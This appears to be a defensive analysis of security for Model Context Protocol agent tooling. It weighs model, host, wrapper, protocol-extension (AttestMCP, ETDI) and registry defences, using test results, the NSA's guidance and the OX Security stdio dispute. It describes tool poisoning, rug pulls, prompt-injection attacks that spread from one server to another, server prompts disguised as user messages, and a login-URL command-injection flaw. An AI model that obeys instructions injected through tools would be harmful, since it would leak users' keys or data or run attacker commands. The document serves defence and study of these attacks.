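| Wrapper | The messages of one server | Pinning, filtering and blocked calls for that server | The user or the user's company |
| Protocol | Whatever the specification requires messages to contain, such as a signature | Nothing by itself, but hosts and servers can reject messages that break its rules | The protocol's maintainers, then the developers of hosts and servers |
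| Registry | The publisher, the package and each published version | Refusal or removal of a listing | The registry's operator |

A guard can't handle every attack from one place. In the WhatsApp case, only the host and the model had the user's request, which named the right recipient. The harmful line in postmark-mcp never appeared in an MCP message, so somebody had to find it in the code. A registry can examine code for all its users.

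### The model

The newest test results favour relying on the model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, poisoned tools misled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in under 2% of cases. A model also has the user's request, so it can recognise that adding two numbers doesn't require a private key. If every agent ran on such a model, few tool-poisoning attacks would succeed even without a wrapper.

But other models in the same test had rates of up to 49.7%, so a company that switches to a cheaper model may lose most of this protection even if its tools stay the same. Resistance to suspicious instructions also doesn't help against false data, which Claude Opus 4.8 usually accepted in the TrustShiftProbe test. A wrapper that withholds changed descriptions does so whichever model the host uses.

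### The host application

The review MCP-DPT calls the host the final programmable control point before a tool runs. The host has the conversation, so it could compare an email's recipient with the person the user named. It also displays the approval dialog, so it can show the whole message. A host can pin tool descriptions just as well as a wrapper can, and for all servers at once.

But users depend on the host's maker to build these checks. *Breaking the Protocol*, by Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot, gives an example involving *sampling*, an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. The server can present its own prompt as a message from the user. Maloyan and Namiot examined Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and Continue 0.9, and none of them showed the user any difference between the server's prompts and the user's own messages. These versions are old, but a user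 who found the problem in a closed application could not have fixed it.

A host also has to enforce its rules in code. Maloyan and Namiot added a sentence to the model's standing instructions telling it never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. Attacks that spread from one server to another still succeeded in 47.2% of cases, down from 61.3%.

### The wrapper

Trail of Bits argues for the wrapper mainly because people can use it now with any server and any host, without changes to either. The wrapper also doesn't rely on a registry's review, which the company says has no standard or even customary process.

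Trail of Bits' claim of compatibility needs some qualification. It predates the July 2026 revision of the protocol by a year. The published code also omits some of the text that non-malicious servers supply, so a server may connect properly but work less well.

A wrapper therefore suits someone who controls the configuration file but not the host. A company that builds its own host has less reason to rely on a wrapper alone, because it can add checks that use the conversation.

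### The protocol

Bhatt and colleagues make the best case for changing the protocol. Their signed tool definitions can identify a publisher at the first connection, which a wrapper cannot do. If all hosts checked signatures, users would get this protection without installing anything.

The ETDI proposal also includes a *policy engine*, a separate program that permits or denies each call. It bases its decision on the tool making the call, the action requested, the file or account involved, and circumstances such as the time and the user's department. Another component records which tools have called one another, which could stop a tool with few permissions from using a more powerful tool to get around its limits.

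Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that these checks add delay, that policies are hard to write, and that somebody would have to certify that hosts and servers don't bypass the engine. Trail of Bits accepts that ETDI could become a robust solution if enough developers adopt it.

A change to the MCP specification can reach developers quickly, but they may take longer to adopt it. Kale reports that all four leading MCP software kits supported the July 2026 revision by the end of its first day. However, the TypeScript kit keeps using the older protocol until a developer opts in. A signature requirement would face the same delay, and a host that rejected unsigned servers too early would lose most of its tools.

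Signatures could also conflict with wrappers. The wrapper mcp-context-protector rebuilds each tool's schema before passing it on, which could invalidate the publisher's signature. The wrapper would have to check the signature itself or forward the signed text unchanged.

### What a protocol extension achieved in a test

Maloyan and Namiot measured attack rates for AttestMCP, their own extension to the protocol. They first ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Overall, 52.8% of the attacks succeeded through MCP, compared with 26.4% when the researchers connected equivalent tools directly as functions. For the three attack types that exist in both set-ups, the gap ranged from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points.

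The attack success rate rose with the number of servers, from 47.8% when the malicious server was the only one to 78.3% when it was one of five.

AttestMCP makes four main changes:

1. A certificate from a recognised authority states which capabilities a server may use. At present, servers declare their own.
2. Each message includes a code that proves its origin and a time limit, so an attacker cannot alter it or send it again later.
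3. A prompt that comes from a server has a label with that server's name, so the client can distinguish it from the user's words.
4. Data may pass from one server to another only with the user's permission.

| Attack | Success through MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile content in documents or other resources | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks that spread to other servers | 61.3% | 8.7% |
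| Prompts sent by a server | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The extension adds only a few milliseconds per message. Its 8.7% attack success rate is harder to interpret, because Maloyan and Namiot measured the same rate in a separate comparison when they banned all data passing between servers, and under that ban agents finished only 61.8% of their tasks. AttestMCP asks the user by default. In the comparison, that setting let agents finish 87.4% of tasks, but 31.7% of attacks succeeded.

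The extension's results also assume that users read every permission request carefully. This and the matching 8.7% suggest that the overall 12.4% rate would be higher in normal use. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who tried to get around the extension, and the three models they tested are all from 2024.

Maloyan and Namiot installed AttestMCP as an addition to the client, so a host could label server prompts and control the flow of data without waiting for a new specification. But certificates require servers and certificate authorities to take part. Even then, a certified server can pass on a hostile document, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to such content.

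### The registry

If a registry refuses a malicious package, nobody can install it from there, so one decision can protect many users without each having to judge the code. A check before publication could also catch a server that is malicious from its first version, which pinning can't do because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

These checks have been weak in practice. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that nine of the eleven MCP registries tested accepted a malicious test entry. Many users also bypass registries. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of 127 installation guides told readers to run a server directly from a GitHub address without checking that the code was unaltered.

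A registry also checks only what the publisher submits, and the operator of a remote server can change the server afterwards without submitting anything new. Rostamzadeh and colleagues therefore treat a rug pull as a problem for both the registry and the host. The registry has the first chance to prevent it, and the host has to contain the damage if the server changes later.

### Where current defences are concentrated

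MCP-DPT, from April 2026, maps 49 attacks against 13 defences. For each attack, Rostamzadeh and colleagues identify the earliest layer that could prevent it and a second layer that could limit the damage. They use six layers, because they separate the client, the server and the network connection. They class wrappers and gateways as defences and give them no layer of their own.

This is how much of each layer the best single defence covers, according to the review's summary:

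| Layer that should act first | Attacks | Highest coverage by one defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model | 9 | 44% |
| Host | 13 | 38% |
| Client | 11 | 36% |
| Server | 6 | 50% |
| Network connection | 4 | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that defences concentrate on tools, which are easy to inspect, and leave the host, the network connection and the supply chain thinly protected. The figures for the host support this, and most of the 13 defences cover no network attacks. The evidence on the supply chain is less clear. The review's summary lists ToolHive, a system for installing and managing MCP servers, as covering all six attacks in that layer, but the detailed chart shows it covering none, so the individual percentages are unreliable.

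In this review, coverage also means that a defence is placed to address an attack, not that it has been shown to stop it. For example, the detailed chart lists MCIP-Guardian as covering tool poisoning, although it stopped almost none of those attacks in Yang and colleagues' test.

### The dispute over commands launched through stdio

In April 2026, OX Security reported what it called a critical flaw in Anthropic's official MCP software kits. The kits start a local stdio server by running whatever command the configuration specifies. Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and declined to change it.

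OX's researchers started with GPT Researcher, an AI research assistant that lets users add an MCP server by entering its launch command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any operating-system command entered this way ran on the machine hosting the assistant. If the command didn't start an MCP server, the user got an error, but only after the command had run. The researchers traced this behaviour to Anthropic's code.

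OX Security found the same pattern in other products and ran commands on six live commercial platforms. It wants the official kits to accept only commands on an approved list, or only those that a server's manifest declares in advance. OX argues that this one change would protect every project built on the kits. Its researchers think it is unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of developers, most of whom are not security engineers, to each find and fix the problem.

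Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user must approve the change to the configuration file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's account that Anthropic also considers checking the input to be the developer's job. The underlying reasoning, according to a Model Context Protocol security page, is that a local server can run any code as soon as it starts, so the kit doesn't try to protect the client and the server from each other. After OX's report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio.

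The two positions fit different situations. If a person adds a server to a desktop application and approves the command, the application does what that person asked when it runs the command. In a web application, a visitor may supply a command that runs on somebody else's machine without the owner's approval. That is the application developer's mistake, though a stricter default in the kit would have made it harder to make. OX also reports that hostile text could make the code editor Windsurf run a command without any user action, so Anthropic's argument about permission doesn't hold there.

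OX's remedy is less complete than the company claims. Its own list of vulnerable products includes Upsonic, which had a list of approved commands that an attacker could bypass. A strict list could also break legitimate servers. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to fix the problem suggests it might be hard to fix without losing functions.

The scale is also uncertain. OX, which sells products that detect this pattern, counted 150 million downloads, but many downloads never lead to an exposed system. Its figure of 200,000 vulnerable installations is an upper estimate.

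As with Cursor's configuration flaw, a wrapper doesn't help much here. OX recommends that developers never let outside input choose the command, and that they run MCP services in a sandbox to limit the damage if a malicious command still runs.

### The NSA's advice

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 doesn't pick one place for protection. It warns against treating MCP's risks as isolated problems that a company can patch at one interface or endpoint, and its recommendations cover most of the system:

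- Choose servers that somebody still maintains, and audit their code with the strictest review the organisation has. Run servers locally when they handle private data.
- Use the operating system to isolate each tool, and deny access to any files and networks it doesn't need.
- Send outgoing connections through a filter that permits only specified addresses.
- Check every argument against the tool's schema, its expected range and the context in which the tool will use it.
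- Sign messages and give them an expiry time, which the protocol does not do by itself.
- Treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.
- Log every call with its exact arguments and the identities involved.

In its advice on inspecting output, the agency judges that MCP-aware security proxies, which include wrappers, are immature and offer partial mitigation at best.

The same document recommends ordinary outgoing proxies, such as Squid, without this reservation. One likely reason is that an ordinary proxy only compares an address with a list, while a guard against prompt injection must interpret language. The NSA reports no tests of its own, but the scarcity of independent tests supports its caution. A company following the guidance would first put limits on files, networks and credentials, then add a wrapper to catch some of the attacks those limits still allow.

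### A wrapper is also a target

A wrapper is another program that reads messages from an untrusted server, and it normally runs with the user's permissions. A flaw in mcp-remote, which relays messages between a host on the user's machine and a remote server, shows what can go wrong. mcp-remote is not a security wrapper, but it occupies the same position.

mcpowered's *MCP security best practices* describes the flaw, which has the public identifier CVE-2025-6514. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the relay the address of the login page. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote passed this address on for opening without making sure it was safe, and it reached the operating system's command shell. A malicious server could therefore send a specially written address that made the user's computer run a command.

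The attack took place during login and did not involve the model. The user might not yet have received a tool list to review, and a guardrail that checks tool descriptions and results would have had nothing to check. Rostamzadeh and colleagues classify it as an attack on a vulnerable client, which can succeed even when the model behaves correctly.

An attacker who took over a security wrapper could read and change everything that passes between the host and the server. They could also obtain any credentials in the server's launch command or settings. A gateway is a more valuable target because it may hold credentials for many servers.

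A local server that isn't isolated could in principle edit the file where mcp-context-protector stores its approvals, and so approve its own new descriptions. Running the server in a container without access to the home folder would prevent this.

The NSA's advice to keep an inventory of MCP software and patch it promptly should therefore apply to the wrapper too. Giving the wrapper narrow credentials reduces what an attacker can gain by compromising it. Each extra message format or guardrail adapter adds code that has to handle hostile input safely, so if a user needs only pinning, a small wrapper that does nothing else exposes less code to attack.
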